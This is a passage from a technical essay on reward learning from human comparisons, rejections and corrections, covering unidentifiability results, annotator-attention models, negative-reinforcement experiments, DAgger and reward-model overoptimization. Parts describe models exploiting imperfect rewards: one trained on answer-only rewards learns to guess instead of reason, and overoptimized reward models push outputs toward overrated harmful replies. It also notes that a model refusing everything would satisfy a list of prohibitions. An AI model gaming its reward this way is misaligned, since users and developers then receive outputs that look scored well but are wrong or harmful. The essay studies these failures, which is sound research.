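Suppose 10 percent of annotators choose reply A, 20 percent choose reply B and 70 percent reject both. The rewards are about −1.9 for A and −1.3 for B, so both replies fall below the cut-off of zero and are unacceptable. If the annotators had been forced to choose between them, B would have won two thirds of the time, and the data wouldn't have shown that both were unacceptable. The cut-off can also vary between prompts, since people tolerate small errors in a story that they wouldn't tolerate in a factual answer.

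The rejections have to stay in the data in their true proportion. If a developer discards half of them to balance the dataset, every reward rises by $\ln 2$, or about 0.7, and a reply that should score −0.5 appears acceptable. One dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, let annotators answer that neither reply was valid. According to *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, its developers used that answer only to clean the data, removing those pairs before training.

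The same paper tests the idea on systems that write several candidate replies and output the highest-scoring one. With an ordinary reward model, unacceptable outputs more than doubled when the system wrote 32 candidates instead of one, presumably because each extra candidate is another chance to overrate a bad reply. The alternative method writes candidates in small batches and outputs one only if it scores above a calibrated threshold. This reduced unacceptable outputs by 70 percent, although the system sometimes gave no answer. The experiments concerned the sentiment of film reviews, so they are weak evidence about dangerous replies.

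The formula works poorly when the replies resemble each other, as replies from a single chatbot often do. Suppose half of the annotators accept a reply when it is the only one offered, which gives it a reward of 0. If the developer instead shows two near-copies of it, the half who rejected the reply will reject both, and the other half will split between them. Each copy then gets 25 percent of the choices, against 50 percent for rejection, so its reward is about −0.7. The reply now seems unacceptable only because the developer showed two versions of it. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* acknowledges that similar options would require a more complicated model of choice.

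Labelling replies one at a time as good or bad avoids this problem. Some training methods already use such labels, including Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes as needing no pairs. Wang and colleagues show that a reward model trained on these labels learns the log-odds that a reply is good, which has a natural zero where good and bad are equally likely.

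Absolute labels depend on each annotator's own standard. Suppose two annotators agree about the quality of every reply, but one accepts anything above 1 point and the other only accepts replies above 3. They will give opposite labels to a reply worth 2 points, even though their comparisons would match. Comparisons avoid this disagreement because they don't involve a cut-off, so a developer who needs one will have to decide whose standard to use.

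## The case that no feedback is enough without a model of the person giving it

Every positive result so far depends on an assumption about how people's judgments relate to what they want. Gold's informant marks an item as unacceptable exactly when it is unacceptable, and annotators in the Bradley-Terry model choose with log-odds equal to the difference in reward. According to the fourth position, a learner can't work out such an assumption from the judgments themselves, however many it sees, so somebody has to supply it.

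### Any reward fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person's behavior as the product of two things. One is a reward $R$, which represents what the person wants. The other is a planner $p$, which turns a reward into actions and includes all the person's skills, false beliefs and biases. If $\pi$ is what the person would do in every possible situation, then

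$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The learner sees only $\pi$ and has to find $R$.

Suppose a woman always chooses tea over coffee. She may prefer tea and be good at getting what she wants. She may prefer coffee and always pick what she wants least. Or she may not care about either and drink tea out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choice. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward fits any behavior $\pi$, because the reward can be paired with a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is.

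More observation won't help, because $\pi$ already covers every situation. This makes the problem worse than the earlier one with the doctor, where watching her prescribe a drug with a different cure rate could show which outcome she valued.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a learner can do because of this ignorance. Whatever the learner does, its loss under some reward is at least half of the largest loss possible. If the learner must serve tea or coffee, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1, serving tea could lose 2 points compared with serving coffee. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other strategy does better.

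### Why a preference for simple explanations may not help

A planner that always picks the worst option seems far-fetched, so it is natural to prefer the simplest explanation. Horning's learner similarly gave simpler grammars a higher prior. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both.

Take any pair that fits the behavior, including the true one. A short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns its program into a program for $\pi$. Another short instruction turns $\pi$ into an absurd pair, such as a reward of zero for everything and a planner that follows $\pi$ regardless. A second absurd pair gives a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. If the extra instructions take $c$ bits, and $K$ is the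 length of the shortest program, then

$$K(\text{absurd pair}) \le K(\text{true pair}) + c.$$

So the absurd pairs are never much more complicated than the truth. To show that a learner would choose one of them, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the true pair to be clearly more complicated than the absurd ones. They argue for this but leave it as a conjecture. A sensible account of a person has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to sway people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so the account seems to need information that the behavior doesn't contain.

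These arguments show that the true pair is complicated, but they leave open whether the absurd pairs are simpler, because the behavior is complicated too. If people act as they do because of what they want and how they plan, the shortest program for their behavior may have to represent both. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one. If a learner halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, even 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely.

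The argument about opposite rewards is harder to escape. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

Someone who perfectly maximizes one reward behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimizes its negative. The two descriptions differ in length by a few bits at most, and either could be shorter, because a program that picks the lowest number is as short as one that picks the highest. Choosing the shorter description is a poor way to decide whether someone loves or hates an outcome, since the result may depend on whether the programmer happened to write down benefits or costs.

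### Corrections and comparisons are behavior too

If a teacher objects to action 17 and approves every other action, her labels fit at least two explanations. The obvious one is that she dislikes only action 17, but she could also be a contrarian who wants only action 17 and objects only to what she wants. Asking her whether she objects to things she dislikes wouldn't help, because her answer is also behavior that needs interpreting, and a contrarian could say yes.

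Gold's theorem still holds, because its target is by definition whatever the labels mark as acceptable. The difficulty arises when the target is what the teacher values and the labels are only evidence of it. Assuming that the labels are truthful is then a very simple model of the teacher.

Nobody seriously believes that annotators are contrarians. They do have limited time, however, and may favor a reply because it is longer, more confident or first on the screen. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry model to represent this:

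$$\ln\frac{P(B \succ A)}{P(A \succ B)} = d + a\,(r_B - r_A).$$

The attention $a$, which is never negative, measures how strongly the real difference in reward affects the choice. The default $d$ is a tendency to pick B for reasons unrelated to its reward. Both can vary from pair to pair. Setting $a$ to 1 and $d$ to 0 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose people choose B over A 70 percent of the time, or log-odds of 0.85. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means B's reward is 0.85 higher than A's. But people may also lean toward B by default, whatever the rewards are. If their attention to the rewards is 1, the same choices fit equal rewards and a default of 0.85. They also fit a default of 1.85 and a reward for A that is 1 point higher than B's, since 1.85 − 1 = 0.85. So a clear majority can choose B even when A is better.

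Xing's Proposition 3 generalizes this. For any comparison data, and any choice of rewards and attention levels, the model fits exactly if we set each pair's default to the observed log-odds minus $a(r_B - r_A)$. A larger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help identify the rewards, because every set of rewards can already fit the choices perfectly.

If all the defaults are known to be zero, a majority shows which output is better, but not by how much. A 70 percent majority could come from a difference of 0.85 with attention of 1, or from a difference of 8.5 with attention of 0.1. Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard to judge because the outputs are nearly equal from those where the important difference is hidden. Annotators might split almost evenly between a correct reply and one with a subtle but dangerous medical error, and Bradley-Terry would score the two as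 almost equally good.

Low attention also makes judgments much less informative. Suppose a learner needs to know which of two outputs is better, with at most a 5 percent chance of error. If attention times the difference in reward is 0.1, the learner needs at least 324 judgments, according to Xing's lower bound. With a tenth of the attention, the learner needs at least 32,400.

### How the right majorities can produce the wrong ranking

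Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when there are no defaults and most people prefer the better output in every pair. In an example adapted from Xing, outputs A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. People prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, A to C 60 percent and B to C 88 percent, because C's faults are easy to see next to B but not next to A.

If people judge each pair 100 times, A wins 120 of its 200 comparisons and B wins 128. When every pair appears equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores rank the outputs by total wins, so B comes first with a score of about 1.11, followed by A with 0.98 and C with 0.

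A developer could detect this problem, because no set of scores fits all three percentages, but could not detect some other errors this way. Suppose A is worth 1 point more than B, but B is longer and people have a default of 2 points in favor of its length. If the default depends only on each reply's own length, the data will match data from people who actually value length, and the Bradley-Terry model will fit perfectly. A reward model can therefore predict people's choices well without having learned what they value.

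### Changing attention and measuring it

Xing suggests two ways to get information that the choices alone don't contain. One is to change how people judge so that they pay more attention to the differences that matter. Suppose a developer doubles the attention in the 70 percent example while the default stays the same. If B is truly better by 0.85 and the default is 0, B's share rises to 85 percent. If the two are equal and the default is 0.85, B's share stays at 70 percent. If A is better by 1 and the default is 1.85, B's share falls to 46 percent.

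The developer can tell which output is better from the direction of the change, without knowing exactly how much attention rose. But she does need to know that attention rose and that the default didn't change. Giving annotators more time might raise their attention without changing the default, or it might only make them more impressed by confident prose.

The other way is to record how people reach their decisions. Xing analyzed an experiment by Tavares and colleagues in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time carried about 0.035 bits of information per judgment about the size of the difference, while the choice itself carried almost none. Each extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with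 a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, although people may also look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it.

Xing offers no proof that response times or gaze would identify the reward. In this experiment, the researchers set the angles, so they knew the true differences and could work out what a slow response meant. With chatbot replies, an annotator who misses an error may decide as quickly as one who correctly sees no error.

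Armstrong and Mindermann consider looking inside the decision process. Alice has a strong hand at poker, but Bob is betting confidently, and she has to decide whether to match his bet or fold. She might match it because she wants money and expects to win, judging by her cards, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and expects to lose, judging by his confidence. Knowing which calculation she performed would tell us what she wants. But with a real person, we would first have to know which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob's confidence.

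### Assuming that people are roughly rational

People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as reasonably rational behavior. Their theorem proves that a learner needs some assumption of this kind, but not that all such assumptions are equally arbitrary. Ruling out planners that systematically defeat their own goals, for example, seems very reasonable.

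People's mistakes can be systematic, but methods for inferring human values usually assume that people choose well apart from random mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Her mistake isn't random, since people tend to underestimate how long things take. Assuming the wrong bias can be just as bad. A learner that assumes she gives too much weight to immediate pleasure might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

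Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could find the biases for itself. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids with rewards on some squares. Some demonstrators were shortsighted, some misjudged risks, and half also made random errors. The learner used a neural network to model how the demonstrator planned. It then chose the best route according to the rewards it had inferred, and the researchers measured how much of the maximum true reward this route earned.

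| What the learner assumed | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---:|
| The demonstrator plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator plans well, with random errors | 79.7% |
| The planner starts out near-perfect, and learning adjusts it | 86.4% |
| The demonstrator's goals are known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Neither near-perfect planning nor known goals | 2.6% |

The learner in the last row had the least useful rewards, yet it predicted the demonstrators' actions in new grids better than any of the others. It predicted the perfect planner's actions correctly 72 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the learner that knew some of the goals. The experiment produced the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described. The network found a planner and a reward that together explained the behavior, but the reward was nearly useless on its own.

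The two learners that adapted to the demonstrator did best on average, but using a neural network to approximate planning lowered their scores. When the demonstrator planned perfectly, they earned about 87 percent of the maximum, while a learner with an exact model of planning earned 98 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, though better networks might change that.

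It is less clear that the approach works for real people. All the demonstrators were simulated, and each had the same bias in every task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods of modeling people's mistakes also assume that people's behavior doesn't change over time, even though people learn. Simulated feedback is common in this field. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-learning algorithms published between 2012 and 2024, which found that fewer than half had been validated with people other than their authors. A simulation that generates choices from the same model the learner assumes can't test whether that model describes people.

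Developers could apply the idea of known goals to comparisons by giving annotators pairs whose correct answer is known. If annotators choose the longer of two equally good replies 70 percent of the time, their bias toward length is about 0.85 in log-odds, and the developer can subtract it when interpreting other comparisons. This assumes that annotators have the same bias on those other pairs. The pairs with known answers will mostly contain replies that people can check, while the most worrying mistakes are in replies that nobody can check easily.

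A person's bias can even help a learner that accounts for it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so her path doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. A learner that models her as an optimist can therefore infer which reward she prefers, while one that models her as rational will misread her.

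### Errors that do no harm

A learner may not need an accurate model of people if the errors in its model don't affect what it does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors are harmless. Suppose the learner believes that a reward $R$ leads to behavior $m(R)$, while the true reward $R^*$ actually leads to $h(R^*)$. With unlimited data, the learner settles on some reward that satisfies

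$$m(R) = h(R^*).$$

The error is harmless if this $R$ always leads to the same decisions as $R^*$. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens exactly when people with any given reward behave as the model predicts for an equivalent reward. Which rewards are equivalent depends on what the learned reward is used for. If the learner has to rank all the ways of behaving in a fixed environment, $R$ can safely differ from $R^*$ only by scaling, by potential shaping (which moves reward between steps), or by redistributing reward between uncertain outcomes, as in the doctor example.

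The same test applies to comparisons. If annotators are half as attentive to every pair as the model assumes, all the inferred reward differences are half their true size, but the ranking is right. This inattention is harmless even though it changes people's choices a lot, reducing a 95 percent majority to 81 percent. A default that adds 0.2 to one reply's apparent reward changes choices much less, turning an even split into 55 to 45, but it can reverse the order of two replies whose rewards differ by 0.1.

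Skalse and Abate's test counts any change in the ranking as a failure, even though choosing a reply that is 0.1 worse may hardly matter. A developer who can limit the size of the errors can often tolerate them. Suppose attention is 1 and no default is larger than 0.5 in either direction. If 70 percent of people choose B, its advantage is between 0.35 and 1.35, so B is certainly better. If 55 percent choose B, A may be better, but by no more than 0.3.

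These limits depend on people noticing how the two replies differ. If attention could be as low as 0.01, B could be 30 points worse than A with the same 55 percent majority and the same limit on defaults.

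## Do marked errors help trained models, and must they be the model's own?

The theorems about marked errors describe a learner that keeps a list of candidates and crosses off any that a label contradicts. Chatbot training instead adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time, so only experiments can show whether marked errors help. The simplest experiment is to train the same model with and without them.

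### A few hundred wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained two copies of a language model on school science questions. One copy learned to give the right answers and the other learned to give wrong ones. To choose between the options in a new question, they scored each option by

$$\ln P_{\text{right}}(\text{option}) - \ln P_{\text{wrong}}(\text{option}),$$

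so the best option is one that the first copy finds likely and the second finds unlikely.

The model, Mistral-7B, chose correctly 60 percent of the time before this training. Training on 6,615 right answers raised that to 66 percent, and subtracting the score produced by the copy trained on wrong answers raised it to 81 percent. The same steps raised Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model, from 52 to 55 percent and then to 73 percent.

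Hamdan and Yuret also report that a wrong answer can improve accuracy ten times as much as a right one, but only during a short stretch of training, between 64 and 256 wrong answers. Going from 64 wrong answers to 128 added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. A few hundred wrong answers can't contain much science, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already knew the right answers and that training helped it tell them apart from plausible alternatives.

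Near misses worked best. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", "salt water" was a more useful wrong answer than a phrase from a different science question. But even irrelevant phrases such as "is playing the piano" raised accuracy to 70 percent, more than all the right answers achieved. Such phrases can't teach a model which chemistry mistakes to avoid. The second copy probably helps partly by measuring how natural a phrase sounds in general, so that subtracting its score stops the system from favoring options that merely sound good.

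*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on the result about near misses by training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. Hamdan and Yuret tested only multiple-choice questions, because a pair of models can't easily write text together. The wrong answers they used also came from the tests, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn from its own mistakes.

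### Penalties without rewards

A model's own mistakes are easy to mark in mathematics, since a program can check the final answer. Developers normally have the model write several answers to each problem, then train it to make the correct ones more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated these two adjustments in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*.

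Before training, the main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved 63.2 percent of test problems on a single attempt. Rewarding only its correct answers raised this to 74.1 percent, and penalizing only its incorrect answers raised it to 75.7 percent. PPO, a standard method that does both, raised it to 76.6 percent.

The difference was larger when the model had 256 attempts at each problem. The untrained model and the model trained on penalties alone each solved 96.9 percent of problems at least once, while the model trained on rewards alone solved 91.2 percent. Rewards made the model repeat solutions it had already found and produce other correct ones less often.

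The way a penalty works explains both the success and its limits. Penalizing an answer lowers its score and raises the score of every alternative in proportion to that alternative's current probability. Zhu and colleagues derive this for single tokens, the word fragments that models write one at a time. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60 percent of the time, the right answer 30 percent and another wrong answer 10 percent. Penalizing the first answer raises the right answer's score three times as much as the other wrong answer's. But if the right answer had a probability of one in a million, almost all the benefit would go to other wrong answers.

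Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, found this kind of failure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, where it was already fairly strong, and on SynLogic, a set of artificial logic puzzles that it could hardly solve.

| Answers used in training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Logic puzzles (SynLogic) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 40.8% | 1.5% |
| Correct and incorrect | 71.0% | 42.6% |
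| Correct only | 70.3% | 24.8% |
| Incorrect only | 68.7% | 1.5% |

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on three models and found that using both right and wrong answers worked best overall. Training only on penalties for wrong answers did almost as well in mathematics but did not help at all on puzzles. One model trained this way eventually produced gibberish, because each penalty moved probability away from its likely words and toward irrelevant ones.

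Zhu and colleagues also report that performance falls if training on penalties alone continues for hundreds of steps. They avoided this by adding rewards at a tenth of their usual weight, and the model scored 76.6 percent on a single attempt and 96.7 percent within 256 attempts. Tang and colleagues got their best results with rewards at half the weight of penalties. Both findings suggest that training should give errors more weight than usual, but neither supports using errors alone.

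### Staying close to the starting model

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, worked out what else a learner needs if it has only rejected outputs. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model and $\pi$ the model in training. Their method maximizes

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected } y}[\ln \pi(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi).$$

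The first term makes rejected outputs less likely. On its own it has no maximum, because the logarithm of a probability can decrease without limit, so training on it alone can ruin the model. The second term penalizes the model for no longer producing what the starting model produced.

Suppose the starting model gives reply A 50 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent, and people reject C. With $\beta$ equal to 5, the model that maximizes the objective gives A 62.5 percent of the time, B 37.5 percent and C never. With $\beta$ equal to 10, the model that maximizes it still gives C 11 percent of the time. Below 5, the objective has no maximum. The right value is 1 divided by the share of replies that people reject. In most of the experiments, the learner rejected half of the outputs, so the right value was 2, which Abdolmaleki and colleagues used.

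In this example, the starting model produces the two acceptable replies, A and B, and the rejection only removes C. If A and B were also unacceptable, removing C would not help. Negative feedback alone therefore depends on a starting model that already behaves acceptably fairly often.

When that condition holds, rejections can be very useful. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a robot to stack objects using 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them bad. Imitating all the recordings earned an average reward of 24. Extra training on the good moves from the first 40,000 attempts raised it only to 26, while training against the bad moves raised it to 77. Using everything gave 93. They acknowledge that they built the dataset to make the effect strong. Also, a learned scoring function, not a person, decided which moves were bad.

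### Better scores are not recovery of the target

These experiments measure how often a trained model succeeds, while the theorems about corrections are about whether a learner finds out what its teacher wants. A model's success rate can rise a great deal even if the model learns nothing from the marks.

The clearest evidence comes from another experiment, in which Wu and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for *incorrect* mathematical answers. Its MATH500 score still rose from 40.8 to 57.0 percent, and random rewards raised it to 57.5. Neither reward favored correct answers, so the improvement must have come from training making better use of abilities the model already had.

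The model may have seen the test before. Given the first 60 percent of a MATH500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 21 percent of the time. But Wu and colleagues found a similar improvement on reasoning tasks that it couldn't reproduce at all, where rewarding incorrect answers raised its score from 27.2 to 60.8 percent. On the SynLogic puzzles, only correct rewards helped much. A test of whether marks carry information therefore has to use a task that the model can't already do.

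Errors can help even when nobody marks them. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) trained models to imitate worked solutions, including some that ended in the wrong answer. These models did better on unfamiliar kinds of problem than models trained only on correct solutions, apparently because many of the failed attempts contained sound intermediate steps. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found the same benefit when a small model had few correct solutions to learn from, but the benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew. The models weren't told which solutions were wrong, so the benefit can't have come from learning to avoid them.

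Accurate marks can also reinforce bad reasoning. When Tang and colleagues rewarded one model only for correct answers, it began to guess instead of reasoning toward the answer. The checker was right about every final answer, but it couldn't distinguish a sound solution from a lucky guess.

To test whether a learner has recovered the target, an experimenter needs cases where the target and a looser rule disagree. In the numbered-actions example, H-17 and H-all differ only on action 17, so the experimenter could tell almost nothing from a model's average score about which one it had learned.

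### Are prohibitions easier to learn than preferences?

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) proposes an explanation for why penalties succeed. Cheng argues that preferences depend on context and involve many qualities at once, so no finite amount of data can specify them, whereas prohibitions are separate, checkable and finite in number. Each new prohibition removes some unacceptable replies and never restores one, so after enough prohibitions, any remaining reply should be roughly acceptable. The paper presents this as a theory with testable predictions and reports no new experiments.

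The convergence argument has a gap, because prohibitions can keep shrinking the set of permitted replies without ever bringing it close to the right set. If a teacher forbids actions 1, 2, 3 and so on, each step removes an action, but infinitely many always remain, and all of them could be unacceptable. Cheng's argument works only if the list of prohibitions is finite and somebody has found them all, whereas the difficulty in Gold's setting was that the exceptions might be unlimited.

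"Do not write malware" is also a general rule, whereas a marked error is a single reply. A learner that sees one forbidden program still has to work out which other programs the rule covers, and security researchers may have good reasons to write some of them. Many prohibitions depend on context as much as preferences do. For example, nobody can check whether a reply follows "Do not give more detail than the reader needs" without knowing the reader. The useful distinction seems to be between precise and vague standards, and either kind can be written as a prohibition.

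A model that refuses every request would also break none of the rules on Cheng's list. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive feedback, and recommends prohibitions mainly for safety, factual accuracy and consistency. This is reasonable, but it means Cheng can no longer claim that any behavior the prohibitions allow will be acceptable.

The experimental support is weaker than it first appears. Cheng relies on results from Zhu and colleagues, in which the model could already solve almost every problem within 256 attempts. Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles are a fairer test of whether prohibitions can teach something new, and the model learned nothing from penalties on those puzzles. Another of Cheng's examples, Kahneman-Tversky optimization, uses good labels as well as bad ones.

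Preference comparisons also contain negative information, since Direct Preference Optimization lowers the probability of the rejected reply relative to the chosen one. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that the rejected replies mostly restrain training early on and affect the model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs only later. Comparing "negative" methods with "preference" methods therefore can't isolate the effect of prohibitions. Cheng's hypothesis remains plausible for rules that people can state exactly and check easily.

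### How small mistakes grow over a long task

The wrong answers in these experiments came from test writers, other models, recordings of robots or the model being trained. The case for using the learner's own mistakes is oldest and clearest in robotics, where each action determines what the learner faces next.

Suppose a program learns to drive by copying an expert. In the situations the expert has shown, it makes a mistake at each step with probability at most $\varepsilon$. After its first mistake, the car is somewhere the expert never drove, and the program may go wrong at every remaining step. If the drive has $T$ steps, a first mistake at step $t$ can spoil $T-t+1$ of them. The expected number of bad steps is therefore at most

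$$\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With one mistake in a thousand steps, this is about 5 bad steps in a drive of 100 steps and about 20 in a drive of 200, so doubling the length quadruples the number of bad steps. More recordings of the same perfect driving would reduce the mistake rate $\varepsilon$, but the program still wouldn't learn from them how to get back onto the road.

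Ross, Gordon and Bagnell addressed this with DAgger, introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) explains that the expert and the program share control of the car, and the expert labels every situation they reach with the right action. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier ones, retrains the program and repeats the process. The program's own mistakes thus determine which situations the expert labels.

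Suppose the retrained program makes a mistake with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations it actually reaches, and each mistake adds at most $u$ bad steps if the expert takes over afterwards. The expected number of bad steps in a drive of $T$ steps is then at most $u\varepsilon T$, which grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. If $u$ is 5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, that is at most half a bad step in 100 steps and one in 200.

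This improvement requires an expert who can give the right action in situations an expert would never get into. The program must be able to fit all the collected situations with few errors, and training must continue until its error rate is low in the situations its own driving now leads to. Mistakes must also be recoverable, because if the car can go over a cliff, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. In tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

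The same argument may not apply to chatbots. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that a language model can only add words to a reply, so it can't delete a bad sentence. It may be able to write a correction, though, and a model that edits files or uses other software can often undo a bad step. Such models also work on longer tasks, so they have more to gain from learning to recover.

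*Motif 3* (2026) describes collecting this kind of correction for one such model. The developers used a preliminary model to find decisions that often led to failure, then obtained corrected actions for similar situations, given everything that had happened up to that point. They trained the final model on this data, starting from an earlier checkpoint. The corrections were therefore based on a related model's failures, which may be close enough, but the final model could still make mistakes that the preliminary model never made.

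### What the judged replies have to cover

Comparisons raise the same problem in another form, because a chatbot may come to write replies unlike any that people compared. Theorists measure this risk by coverage. Let $\mu(y)$ be the share of reply $y$ in the judged data. Raheja and Pochhi define global coverage with constant $C$ to mean that, for each prompt and every possible chatbot $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right] \le C.$$

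The condition must hold for every possible chatbot, including one that always gives the same reply, so every possible reply must make up at least $1/C$ of the data. This can't realistically be met for ordinary language, which allows far more replies than anyone could judge. Partial coverage applies the same condition only to the best chatbot. If that chatbot always gives one reply, which makes up 1 percent of the data, then $C$ is 100.

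According to Raheja and Pochhi, Song and colleagues proved that methods such as Direct Preference Optimization, which fit a fixed set of comparisons, need global coverage to be sure of finding the best chatbot. Reinforcement learning that samples new replies during training needs only partial coverage.

A small example shows where the difference comes from. The starting model gives reply A 60 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 10 percent. People compare only A and B, and prefer A with log-odds of 1. With $\beta$ equal to 1, Direct Preference Optimization fits these choices perfectly if the trained model gives A about 5.4 times as often as B. The trained model could then give A 80 percent of the time, B 15 percent and C 5 percent, but it could also give A 5.4 percent, B 1 percent and C 93.6 percent, because the comparisons don't limit how often it gives C.

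Reinforcement learning samples C during training and applies the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the reward model scores A at 1 and both B and C at 0, the trained model gives C 5 percent of the time, which is the sensible result. But nobody judged C, so its score is a guess. If the reward model scores C at 5, the trained model gives it 88 percent of the time despite the penalty. If scores are capped at 2, the trained model gives C at most 28 percent of the time. So partial coverage is enough only if something keeps the reward model's scores reasonable for replies that nobody judged.

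In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that training on the best-fitting reward can fail, while training on a pessimistic estimate does better when the data has suitable coverage. If one reply's score is between 1.9 and 2.1 and another's is between 1 and 5, the pessimistic learner chooses the first because its lowest possible score is higher, even though the second has a higher midpoint. This protects the learner from overrated replies but also makes it avoid good replies that people rarely judged.

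### New outputs without new judgments

Swamy and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning and direct fitting have the same set of solutions, whatever the data cover, if the reward model and the chatbot can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the best fit exactly. This seems at first to contradict the theorem about coverage, but it fits the example of C. Direct fitting leaves the probability of C open, reinforcement learning leaves its score open, and each possible score corresponds to one possible probability.

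They argue that training a reward model on the comparisons can lose some of the information they contain about what people want, but can't add any. Sampling new replies for that reward model to score can't add any either.

In practice, however, methods that sample new replies work better than methods that use only a fixed dataset. Swamy and colleagues cite comparisons by academic, industrial and open-source teams that found this, including Tajwar and colleagues (2024). To find out why, Swamy's team trained chatbots to summarize online posts. They used the same optimizer for both approaches, and they started the reward model from the same checkpoint as the chatbot and trained it on the same data. They found evidence against several explanations, including that new samples just keep the chatbot closer to its starting point.

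They favor the explanation that judging a summary is often easier than writing one. A simple reward model can then learn the standard from fewer comparisons than the chatbot would need to learn it directly, and reinforcement learning only has to find chatbots that do well by that simple standard. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) offers some support from programming. A grading model that could solve 43 percent of a set of software problems helped train a model that could solve 48 percent, although the grader may have benefited from access to the known solutions.

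In this research, the trained model produced the new replies, but a reward model scored them and people supplied no further judgments. The experiments therefore don't test learning from a model's own errors, though they are often taken as evidence for it. If the existing reward model wrongly gives action 17 a high score, sampling action 17 more often will only produce more high scores. Corrections add information only if someone who knows the target looks at the new outputs.

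### How training finds the reward model's mistakes

Training changes which mistakes matter, so there is reason to look again. Suppose the starting model writes a certain harmful reply once in a million times, and the reward model scores it 20 points too high, while every other reply scores 0. With $\beta$ equal to 1, training multiplies the odds of the harmful reply by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The trained model then gives it 99.8 percent of the time. An error of 20 points is extreme, but if $\beta$ is 0.1, an error of 2 points has the same effect.

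A test on the starting model's replies would almost certainly have missed this. Fluri and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A small enough average error in the reward model guarantees that the trained agent performs nearly as well as possible. But for any fixed error, however small, some plausible ways of collecting the data allow the agent to do very badly. How small the error must be depends on the data and on how strongly training optimizes the learned reward, so a test score alone can't show whether it is small enough.

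Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimized against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When the system picked the best of several candidate replies, the large model's score closely followed

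$$d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far selection has moved the outputs. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = a/2b$, and moving twice as far as that cancels the whole improvement.

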